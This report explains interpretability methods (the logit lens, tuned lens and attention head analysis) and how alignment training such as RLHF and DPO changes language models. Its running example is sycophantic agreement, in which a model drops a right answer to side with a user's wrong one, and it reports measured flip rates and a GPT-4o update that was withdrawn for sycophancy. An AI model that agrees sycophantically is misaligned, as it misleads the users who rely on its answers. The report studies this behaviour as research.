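# Using the logit lens and attention head analysis to trace what alignment training changes inside language models

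## What are the parts of a language model, and what is alignment training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The logit lens and attention head analysis are two methods for examining the steps between the text and the prediction. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks. The logit lens decodes the network's intermediate layers into the words it would predict if processing stopped there. Researchers use attention head analysis to find the small components, called attention heads, that carry a particular piece of information from one place in the text to another.

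Much of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to side with a user who is wrong. One sentence in a prompt can trigger it, and researchers can measure it against a known right answer. Alignment training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, is an obvious possible cause. Testing whether it is the cause requires some knowledge of the network's parts and what the training does to them.

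### One question through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of near-identical layers. To see how one works, it helps to follow a single question through it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) illustrate their experiments with a four-option science question whose right answer is (D), Helium, and whose wrong options include (B), Hydrogen. The prompt contains the question, the options and an instruction to answer. It ends with the beginning of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the model produces a letter next. One of the models they study is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download its weights, the roughly eight billion numbers that training has set.

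The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model in the same family, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A lookup table called the embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8B model.

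From this point on, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding its output. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless a later component removes it by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports hints that some components do this.

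Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward network.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions into the current one. At a given position it compares the current vector with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and the comparison yields a set of attention weights that add up to 1. It then takes a transformed copy of each of those vectors, multiplies it by its weight, and adds the total to the residual stream at the current position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of one head at position *i* is

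$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* as the layer receives it, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what part of $x_j$ gets copied and in what form it arrives. It is set by training and is the same for every prompt. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies information from, which depends on the attention weights, is separable from what it copies, which depends on $W_{OV}$. When researchers say that a head "reads" from one position and "writes" to another, they mean only this multiplication and addition. In the helium question, a head working at the last position might put most of its weight on the text of option (D) and copy something that identifies that option.

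The condition $j \le i$ in the formula means that the vector at each position can contain information only about that token and the ones before it. Only the last position, the open bracket after "I believe the answer is", therefore has access to the entire prompt. The model also predicts the answer letter from this position, so most of the experiments on sycophancy measure or alter the residual stream there.

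The MLP processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues report an influential interpretation of this block as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the residual stream and the second adds the content associated with each pattern.

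After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. (A similar step precedes every attention and MLP block.) The unembedding, one more matrix, then converts the vector into a single raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities the model applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

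$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token *t*. Some invented numbers may help. Say the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 2 and 5, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Softmax gives D a probability of 68 per cent, B 25 per cent, and A and C about 3 per cent each. Adding the same amount to all four logits would leave these probabilities as they were. Only the gaps matter, which is why experimenters usually report the logit of one answer minus the logit of another.

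### The residual stream as a sum

Since every component adds its output to the same running vector, the vector that reaches the end is a sum with one term per component:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \Big( \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head output} + \text{MLP output} \Big)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the sum has 1,057 terms at each position: the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. Elhage and colleagues set out this description of a transformer in 2021, and both methods depend on it. The unembedding is a linear map, so applying it to the whole sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Each head and MLP therefore makes its own identifiable contribution to the logits of "B" and "D". In the invented example, a head that added 2 to the logit of "B" would by itself change the answer from "D" to "B" and give "B" a probability of 71 per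 cent.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a partial sum, such as the sum through the first sixteen layers. This is possible because a partial sum is the same kind of vector as the full sum. In attention head analysis, one can remove or replace a single term while leaving the others in place.

The equation leaves out the final normalisation, which divides the whole vector by a measure of its size, so each term's share in the logits depends on all the other terms. Researchers usually get round this by fixing the divisor at its value in the run they are studying, which makes the arithmetic linear again, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. More important for what follows, a term's contribution to the logits is only its direct effect. A head in layer 12 also changes the input of everything from that layer's MLP onwards, and it may heavily influence the answer through those later components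 while adding almost nothing directly to any letter's logit.

### From base model to instruct model

Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights to make the next token in a very large body of text as probable as possible. The resulting base model contains a great deal of factual knowledge but does little besides continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model treating an instruction as a passage to complete.

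Alignment training turns the base model into an instruct model, the kind people use in a chat window. Much of the literature uses the broader term "post-training". Three techniques matter for this report.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first stage of alignment training, makes the model more likely to produce the responses in a collection of good examples. From these examples, the model learns to recognise an instruction and answer in the expected style.

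Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the model more likely to produce answers that score highly on a learned measure of human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the higher scores. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far, as *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how values change over the course of post-training, sets out. In symbols, training maximises the average of

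$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over prompts *x* and the model's own answers *y*. The first term is the reward. In the second, $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each human-labelled pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model, because $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ can serve as the reward. The full reward has another term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. In practice, unlike in RLHF, the model learns from answers already in the dataset and does not generate new ones during training.

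According to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, modern recipes typically combine SFT, DPO and some form of reinforcement learning, and the reward need not come from human preferences alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the factors the company considers. OpenAI published it after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April 2025, days after releasing it.

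Preference training could make a model sycophantic. If the people who compare answers tend to favour the one that agrees with them, a model trained on their comparisons will learn to agree. Experiments have to measure how much of the sycophancy in actual models comes from this source, and the base model may already be sycophantic.

### Sycophantic agreement and the paired prompts

The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that need not occur together. In sycophantic agreement, a model adopts the user's wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Sycophantic praise is flattery of the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, illustrate the difference with a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A reply of 5 is sycophantic agreement, while a reply that calls the user brilliant is sycophantic praise, whatever number it gives. If the user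 had claimed 6, a reply of 6 would have been genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues also find that models represent agreement and praise separately, but most of the evidence on the internals of sycophancy is about agreement, as is most of what follows.

The clause "would otherwise get right" is essential to the definition. If a model cannot work out 18 − 12 and repeats the user's answer of 5, the user's opinion has not displaced a right answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore keep only questions that the model answers correctly, confidently and consistently across rewordings when nobody has stated a view.

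Researchers test for sycophantic agreement with a pair of prompts. The plain prompt is the helium question above, and the opinion prompt adds one sentence from the user, "I believe the answer is (B)". If the model answers D to the plain prompt and B to the opinion prompt, it has flipped. The pair is useful for studying internals as well as behaviour because the question and options are worded the same in both prompts. Any difference between the two runs at the final position must therefore come from the added sentence.

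Studies don't all apply the same filter, which affects the rates they report. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a user's opinion before questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The opinion was one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. Their seven models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. These rates cover every question, including those the model would have got wrong without the opinion. Chen and colleagues also used MMLU, but counted only questions that the model answered correctly under the plain prompt and still answered correctly when the letters or texts of the options were swapped. They then tried all three wrong options as the user's opinion, and at least one of them flipped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer on 32.8 per cent of the remaining questions. The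 stricter filter fits the definition better, though trying three opinions per question makes a flip more likely. The two percentages are not comparable, and a lower rate in one paper is not evidence that its models were less sycophantic.

Alignment training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. The base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B have the same layers and the same heads in the same places, so a researcher can compare a given head before and after training. Comparing outputs alone would not show which internal step changed. If the base version answers D to the opinion prompt and the instruct version answers B, the training may have strengthened the heads that bring the user's stated answer to the final position, or it may have left those heads unchanged and weakened whatever retrieves the right answer from the options.

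## How does the logit lens read a prediction from a middle layer?

A researcher can use the logit lens to read the scores for A, B, C and D on the helium question after every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and look for the layer where one letter's score rises above the others.

### Deriving the lens

Let $h_l$ be the residual stream at the last position after layer $l$, and let $F_k$ stand for everything that layer $k$ adds to it, attention heads and MLP together. In a model with $L$ layers, the final vector is $h_l$ plus the additions of all later layers, so the model's real logits are

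$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)\, W_U$$

where Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens simply sets the sum over later layers to zero:

$$\text{lens}_l = \text{Norm}(h_l)\, W_U, \qquad p_l = \text{softmax}(\text{lens}_l)$$

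A researcher runs the model once, saves $h_l$, normalises it, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and applies softmax. The method needs no training. *Lenses*, a teaching page on these techniques (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), contrasts it with probing, where researchers must train a separate classifier for each layer on labelled examples.

The normalisation matters because training fitted the unembedding to vectors of a standard size. Without it, a longer vector would produce wider gaps between the logits, and the lens would show more confidence at that layer just because the vector was longer.

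At the last layer the sum has no terms left, so the lens gives exactly the model's real output. Researchers can check their code by comparing the two. Rana (2026) confirmed that they matched for every prompt in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often disobeys an instruction not to use a certain word. The first version of the paper applied the normalisation twice at the last layer. Rana corrected this and several other errors and reran all the experiments.

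The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this for earlier layers. One could build a network that produces exactly the same outputs as a given transformer, but whose layers each start by rotating the vector they receive. The rotations would lose no information, but applying the unembedding to a middle layer would produce gibberish because the vector would be in the wrong coordinates. This thought experiment comes from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the pseudonymous blog post that named the logit lens.

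The post gives two reasons why trained transformers mostly avoid this. Each layer adds to a shared vector, so information stays in the same coordinates by default, and training would move it only if that had some advantage. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. As a rough illustration, one change of size 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four changes of size 1 add 4 in total. The vector therefore tends to move towards the final prediction in small steps. Neither reason is a proof, and on some models the lens gives poor readings until the last few layers.

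### What the layers of GPT-2 showed

The post studied the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers, a vector of 1,600 numbers at each position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vectors at both ends of the network can be interpreted as tokens in the same coordinates. The post's author, nostalgebraist, wanted to know whether the vectors in between could be interpreted this way too.

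The main test text was part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The top tokens were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses that later layers refined. Some positions skipped a phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". The lens readings converge on the model's own output, which may be wrong. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" before the model's final prediction of a comma, but the real text continued with "billion".

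By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction usually ranked near the top, even where it was not yet first. The input token seemed to disappear from the ranking immediately. To measure this, nostalgebraist used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. After a single layer, the lens distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input token.

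The post later softened this claim. A reader pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, since its value can change when the two distributions are swapped. New plots comparing each layer with the input still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. In many cases the input token kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

Another test used a text containing the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens at the position where the model made this prediction until the very last layers. The network must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, but the lens showed no sign of it at that position in most layers.

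An earlier paper, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020), applied much the same technique to BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and found nearly the opposite result. BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any of its hidden layers. The results probably differ because BERT predicts the token at each position, while GPT-2 predicts the next one.

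In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) later measured the early guesses in four models using the tuned lens, a variant with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model built for research, more than 75 per cent of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Around 80 per cent of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. The researchers explain the pattern as a fallback, because a very common word is the safest guess when little context is available yet.

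### From scores to an answer letter

The lens returns tens of thousands of numbers per layer, which researchers have to reduce to something they can plot. The simplest choice is the top token. This is a crude measure for multiple-choice questions, because an unrelated word may rank first in a middle layer even when "D" is already well ahead of the other letters. Tracking the rank of "D" in the whole vocabulary would show it rising before it reached first place.

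A third option is the logit difference between two answers. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) recommend reading logits and probabilities together. Logits can reveal that a component is pushing an answer down even when the answer's probability is too close to zero to show the effect. Probabilities show how the answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, and researchers can compare them across models whose logits have different scales.

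Many studies apply softmax to the four answer letters alone. In this restricted softmax, the four probabilities add up to 1 and chance is 0.25. Take some invented readings from the helium question under the opinion prompt, where the user has suggested B and the right answer is D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, logit | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Layer 10, restricted probability | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
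| Layer 20, logit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 20, restricted probability | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

At layer 10, B is ahead by a tenth of a logit. That isn't enough to call B the model's answer, because a lead this small can come from a preference for a letter regardless of the question. When Gupta and colleagues tracked MMLU answers through Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter kept changing in the middle layers, with some bias towards A. Wiegreffe and colleagues guard against such biases by asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time.

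At layer 20, B's lead over D is large enough to be meaningful. If the model skipped its remaining layers, it would give B about 2.7 times the probability of D. It might still not answer B, because the restricted softmax leaves out every token except the answer letters. If an unrelated word had a logit of 12 at this layer, B's probability over the full vocabulary would be about 0.0003, but its restricted probability would still be 0.68.

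For this reason, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, also add up the full-vocabulary probability of all the permitted answers. Their questions are short family stories in which the model has to work out how two people are related, and the permitted answers are fourteen words such as "aunt" and "grandson". They count separately how often the right word is the top token overall and how often it ranks first among the fourteen. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, accuracy on the longest stories was as high as 50 per cent in the middle layers but fell to 10 per cent at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers suspect the drop was partly due to the prompt's format, which differed from the one used in the model's post-training.

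A restricted readout can also leave out important tokens. Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the answer options as Q, Z, R and X and found that two of their models sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. A plot of only Q, Z, R and X would not have shown this.

The word that leads at layer 20 may not be the model's final answer. Rana's experiments include an example, using words that the model was very likely to produce without the instruction. In the prompts where the model obeyed, the forbidden word's average lens probability at the last layer was 0.93 without the instruction and 0.22 with it. With the instruction, the probability rose until around layer 25 of 28 before falling, so someone who stopped reading at layer 25 would have wrongly predicted that the model would disobey.

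The lens also can't establish that the user's suggestion reached the last position between layers 10 and 20, as the table might suggest. The restricted probabilities depend only on the gaps between four logits. Three numbers determine all of those gaps, so the probabilities reflect only three directions in a normalised vector of 4,096 numbers. Information about the suggestion could be present in any of the other directions. Chen and colleagues call information "output-ready" once it lies along the answer tokens' unembedding directions, and this readout can detect it only in that form.

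Wiegreffe and colleagues found such a delay in Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run and measures the change in output. On a simple task about colours, replacing the vector after layer 24 was enough to change which letter the model chose. The largest increases in the letter's lens score came later, at layers 26 and 29. The vector therefore contained the information that determined the answer before that information had much effect on the lens score.

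The table alone can't show that the user's sentence caused B's lead either, because the model might have favoured B anyway. That takes a comparison with the plain prompt, and one way to make it is to calculate the KL divergence between the two runs at the same layer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P$ is the lens distribution in the plain run, $Q$ is the one in the opinion run, and the sum runs over tokens. Wang and colleagues compare two runs this way, whereas nostalgebraist compared different layers of the same run. Suppose the plain run gave the logits in the table, but with those of B and D swapped. Over the four letters, the divergence would be about 0.003 at layer 10 and 0.43 at layer 20, so the added sentence would hardly change the readout at layer 10 but would change it a good deal at layer 20. The divergence doesn't show which answer gained,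 so Wang and colleagues also track the scores of the right answer and the user's answer separately.

### When does a model settle on an answer?

Several studies have used these readouts to find the depth at which an answer emerges. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rise to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the network, and the model selects one of them in the second half. To check this without a lens, they took the vector from a run on a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late layer. In the family stories of Curth and colleagues, the relationship words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network, across models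 of up to 14 billion parameters.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) try to locate a single "hard decision layer" in each model. They tested four instruct models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, reducing the options to four where necessary. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. At every layer, the researchers ranked the four answer letters by their lens logits, recorded the rank of the letter the model finally chose, and averaged this rank over the questions. The hard decision layer is the one where the average rank improves most over the previous layer.

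CommonsenseQA is a dataset of questions about everyday knowledge. The accuracy columns below give the percentage of its questions on which the correct letter had the highest lens logit of the four answer letters.

| Model | Layers | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it on | Accuracy at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18 (23 on one dataset) | 24 | 63 | 80 |
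| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 32 | 20 | 45 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 | 25 | 26 | 87 | 86 |
| Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct | 40 | 32 (33 on one dataset) | 30 | 56 | 72 |

The decision layer is nearly the same across datasets. The paper calls it "invariant", but there are two exceptions, both on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions on which all four models did badly. In the two models tested, the layer did not change when questions had three or five options instead of four, or when the options were numbered. The larger models reached their decision layer at a smaller fraction of their depth, from 56 per cent in Llama to 80 per cent in Granite, but four models from four developers are too few to establish a trend.

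How sudden the decision is depends on the model. Some layer must always show the largest improvement, so the evidence for a sudden decision is the size of that improvement. In Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the average rank of the final answer went from 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer, which left almost nothing for the later layers to change. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it went from 2.72 to 1.97, so the final answer still ranked only about second on average at the supposed decision layer. Mistral's accuracy was already 45 per cent before its decision layer, well above chance, which also suggests a more gradual process.

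The location in Llama has some independent support. Chen and colleagues found that under the plain prompt, the right answer's restricted probability in the same model rises sharply from layer 17. They number the layers from 0, while the formulas in *The Hard Decision Layer* number them from 1, so their layer 17 appears to be layer 18 in that paper.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also report that the decision layer survives fine-tuning, and conclude that it is a property of the architecture rather than of training. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The layer stayed the same in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from 23 to 18, in line with the other datasets. These results are too narrow to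 support the conclusion, because the models labeled "base" in this comparison are instruct models that had already gone through alignment training. The experiment shows only that a little further training on multiple-choice questions rarely moves the layer. Testing whether alignment training moves it would require the same measurement on the models before that training.

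## When does the logit lens mislead?

A decision layer measured with the logit lens depends on the lens as well as on the model. Applying the unembedding after layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assumes that layer 18 stores information about the answer in the same form as the last layer, and that the later layers add nothing. Both assumptions are only approximately true, and on some models they fail so badly that the lens produces nonsense at most layers.

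### Drift between layers

The way a model stores information changes gradually with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They measured it in Pythia-12B by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how much each number in the residual stream varies and which numbers vary together. Two directions with extreme variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the raw comparison. With these directions removed, the matrices became steadily less alike as the distance between layers grew. The last layer, whose output the unembedding normally decodes, often differed sharply from the layers before it.

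GPT-2 drifts little enough for the lens to work reasonably well. In 2021 nostalgebraist reported that the lens failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried running the middle vector through the model's last layer before decoding it, which helped only partly. On an excerpt from a paper's abstract, this extended lens still gave no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens also struggled on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token was often the input token. On the helium question, that would be the open bracket at the end of the prompt.

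The lens works better on the models common in sycophancy research, though mainly in their later layers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of how far open models can explain closed ones, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to four sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 500 true-or-false questions about short passages. Almost all of the separation between readings for "true" and "false" questions appeared in the second half of the network. Over the full vocabulary, the lens distribution came within a KL divergence of 0.1 of the final output only in the last one to three layers. When an answer shows up this late, the model may not have worked it out any earlier, or it may have stored it in a form the lens could not decode.

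### Bias towards certain tokens

Even where the lens gives sensible words, it assigns too much probability to some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens distribution at each layer and the model's final distribution over the same large body of text, then calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. This measure separates bias from other errors, because a lens that was uncertain or often wrong could still match the final output on average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a model about 75 times larger, was 0.0068 bits.

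Bias makes it risky to interpret a rising curve as a change in the model's prediction. If the lens gives a token too little probability in every middle layer, the token's probability will on average rise towards the end, whatever the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues found clear bias on true-or-false questions. In all five models, the lens gave one answer a substantial lead before the first layer had run. This lead could not depend on the question, because at that point the vector at the last position contains only the embedding of a token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

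Comparing the opinion prompt with the plain prompt removes much of this error. Suppose that at layer 12 the lens adds 2 to the logit of B on every prompt. Subtracting the plain prompt's B-minus-D gap from that of the opinion prompt would cancel the extra 2. (The cancellation is only approximate, because the normalisation divides the two vectors by different amounts.)

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both drift and bias. Before decoding the vector $h_l$ from layer $l$, it multiplies it by a trained matrix $A_l$ and adds a trained vector $b_l$:

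$$\text{tuned}_l = \text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\, W_U$$

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds another vector. The matrix changes the coordinates. For example, in a model whose vector has only two numbers, the unembedding might read evidence for D from the first number while layer 10 stores it in the second. The plain lens would show no evidence for D in the vector (0, 3), but a matrix that swapped the two numbers would turn it into (3, 0), which the unembedding could use. The added vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average, which the plain lens treats as zero.

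Each layer gets its own map. Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and then minimises

$$\text{average over text of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{tuned}_l)\big)$$

while the model's own weights and its unembedding stay fixed. The researchers used 250 training steps with about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The target is the model's own final output, whether right or wrong. They chose this target because a probe trained on correct answers may learn to work out things that the model itself has not.

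The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the plain logit lens in every model family tested, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer of Pythia-12B usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). This supports the idea that the coordinates drift gradually from layer to layer.

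A trained map could still rely on patterns that predict the output but play no part in producing it, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the residual stream's component along it to its average over the dataset. They then removed the same directions from the real model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. But directions that barely affected the lens still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

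The second test checked whether the lens distribution and the model's final output shift in the same way when the vector at a layer is changed. The researchers took the ten most influential directions at that layer, replaced the vector's components along them with values from another text, and compared the two shifts. In Pythia-160M, the shifts matched better at later layers. At every layer, they matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the plain one.

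### Predictions the layer has not yet made

The causal tests support the claim that the tuned lens relies on information the model also uses, but they don't show when the model reaches a prediction. For example, a vector from a middle layer might indicate only that the answer will be a colour. Later layers need that information, but a trained map can also use it to guess "red" before the model has computed which colour it is.

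*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before giving its colour. The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38 per cent of the way through the network, with "Mars" ranked lower in some layers. The plain lens gave fragments such as "vah" until 58 per cent, then "Mars", then "red". On a prompt containing a protein sequence, the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence and missed the intermediate concepts.

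The same could happen with sycophancy. Text that states an answer often repeats it, so a tuned lens might show B as soon as the vector contains the information that the user suggested B, even if the model has not yet computed its answer. This is an inference from the tests on Claude, but it is a reason for caution when only the tuned lens shows an early rise in B.

The tuned lens had a different problem in the first third of the network, where the trained matrix did almost nothing and the advantage over the plain lens came from $b_l$ alone. That vector is the same for every prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers. This is unsurprising, because a lens that can extract nothing useful from a vector minimises the average KL divergence by always returning the model's average output distribution, in which common words dominate. Some of the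 very common words that Gupta and colleagues found with a tuned lens after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B could therefore have come from the lens.

### How much the choice of lens changes the results

In *Darkness Visible*, a preprint about the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses at every layer to 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, far fewer than the models in sycophancy studies. The table gives the percentage of positions where each lens's top token was the actual next token, with layers numbered from 0.

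| Layer | Plain lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

At layer 5, the tuned lens was right nearly twice as often as the plain lens. The plain lens reached the same accuracy two layers later, so a researcher who used it with a fixed threshold to decide when predictions appear would place them about a sixth of the network later. The overall pattern was nearly the same under both lenses, with accuracy rising slowly at first and faster from layer 7.

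In Balogh's results, correct readings also sometimes disappear in later layers. Under the tuned lens, the right token ranked first at some layer for 47 per cent of positions, but the final output was right for only 39 per cent. So for about 8 per cent of positions, the right token ranked first and was then displaced. Later layers may have overridden a good prediction, or the lens may have produced the right token by chance when the model was not predicting it. The same ambiguity affects claims that a model "knew" the right answer in a middle layer before it output the user's wrong answer.

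The choice of lens can change the sign of a correlation. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the questions Pythia-12B learned later in training were also those whose top answer settled in later layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks. With the logit lens, it was higher than with the tuned lens on three tasks but negative on two. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was −0.34, compared with 0.59 for the tuned lens.

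Another of their experiments resembles the opinion prompt. They altered multiple-choice prompts by adding an instruction to print a particular wrong answer, recorded the probability of each answer at every layer, and used a standard outlier detector to pick out the altered prompts. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of film-review questions, the detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the plain lens. On science questions, the plain lens did slightly better, at 0.70 against 0.64. A detector that used the middle layer's vector without any lens did at least as well as the tuned lens on most tasks.

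Chlenski and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing the plain lens with a tuned one did not noticeably change their results. They measured how similar different models were, at each depth, in which sentences of a prompt affected the answer. They describe the lens comparison as exploratory because it used one random seed, 100 held-out prompts and only some of the layers. Their measure may also be unusually robust to the choice of lens, because it depends on the difference between readings of a prompt with and without a sentence, and much of any constant bias cancels out. Comparisons between plain and opinion prompts have the same advantage.

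### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third method, which corrects for drift without training a map to predict the output. Their Jacobian lens uses the model's own gradients to estimate how a small change in a middle vector would affect the final one. For layer $l$ they compute

$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}, \qquad \text{lens}_l = \text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\, W_U$$

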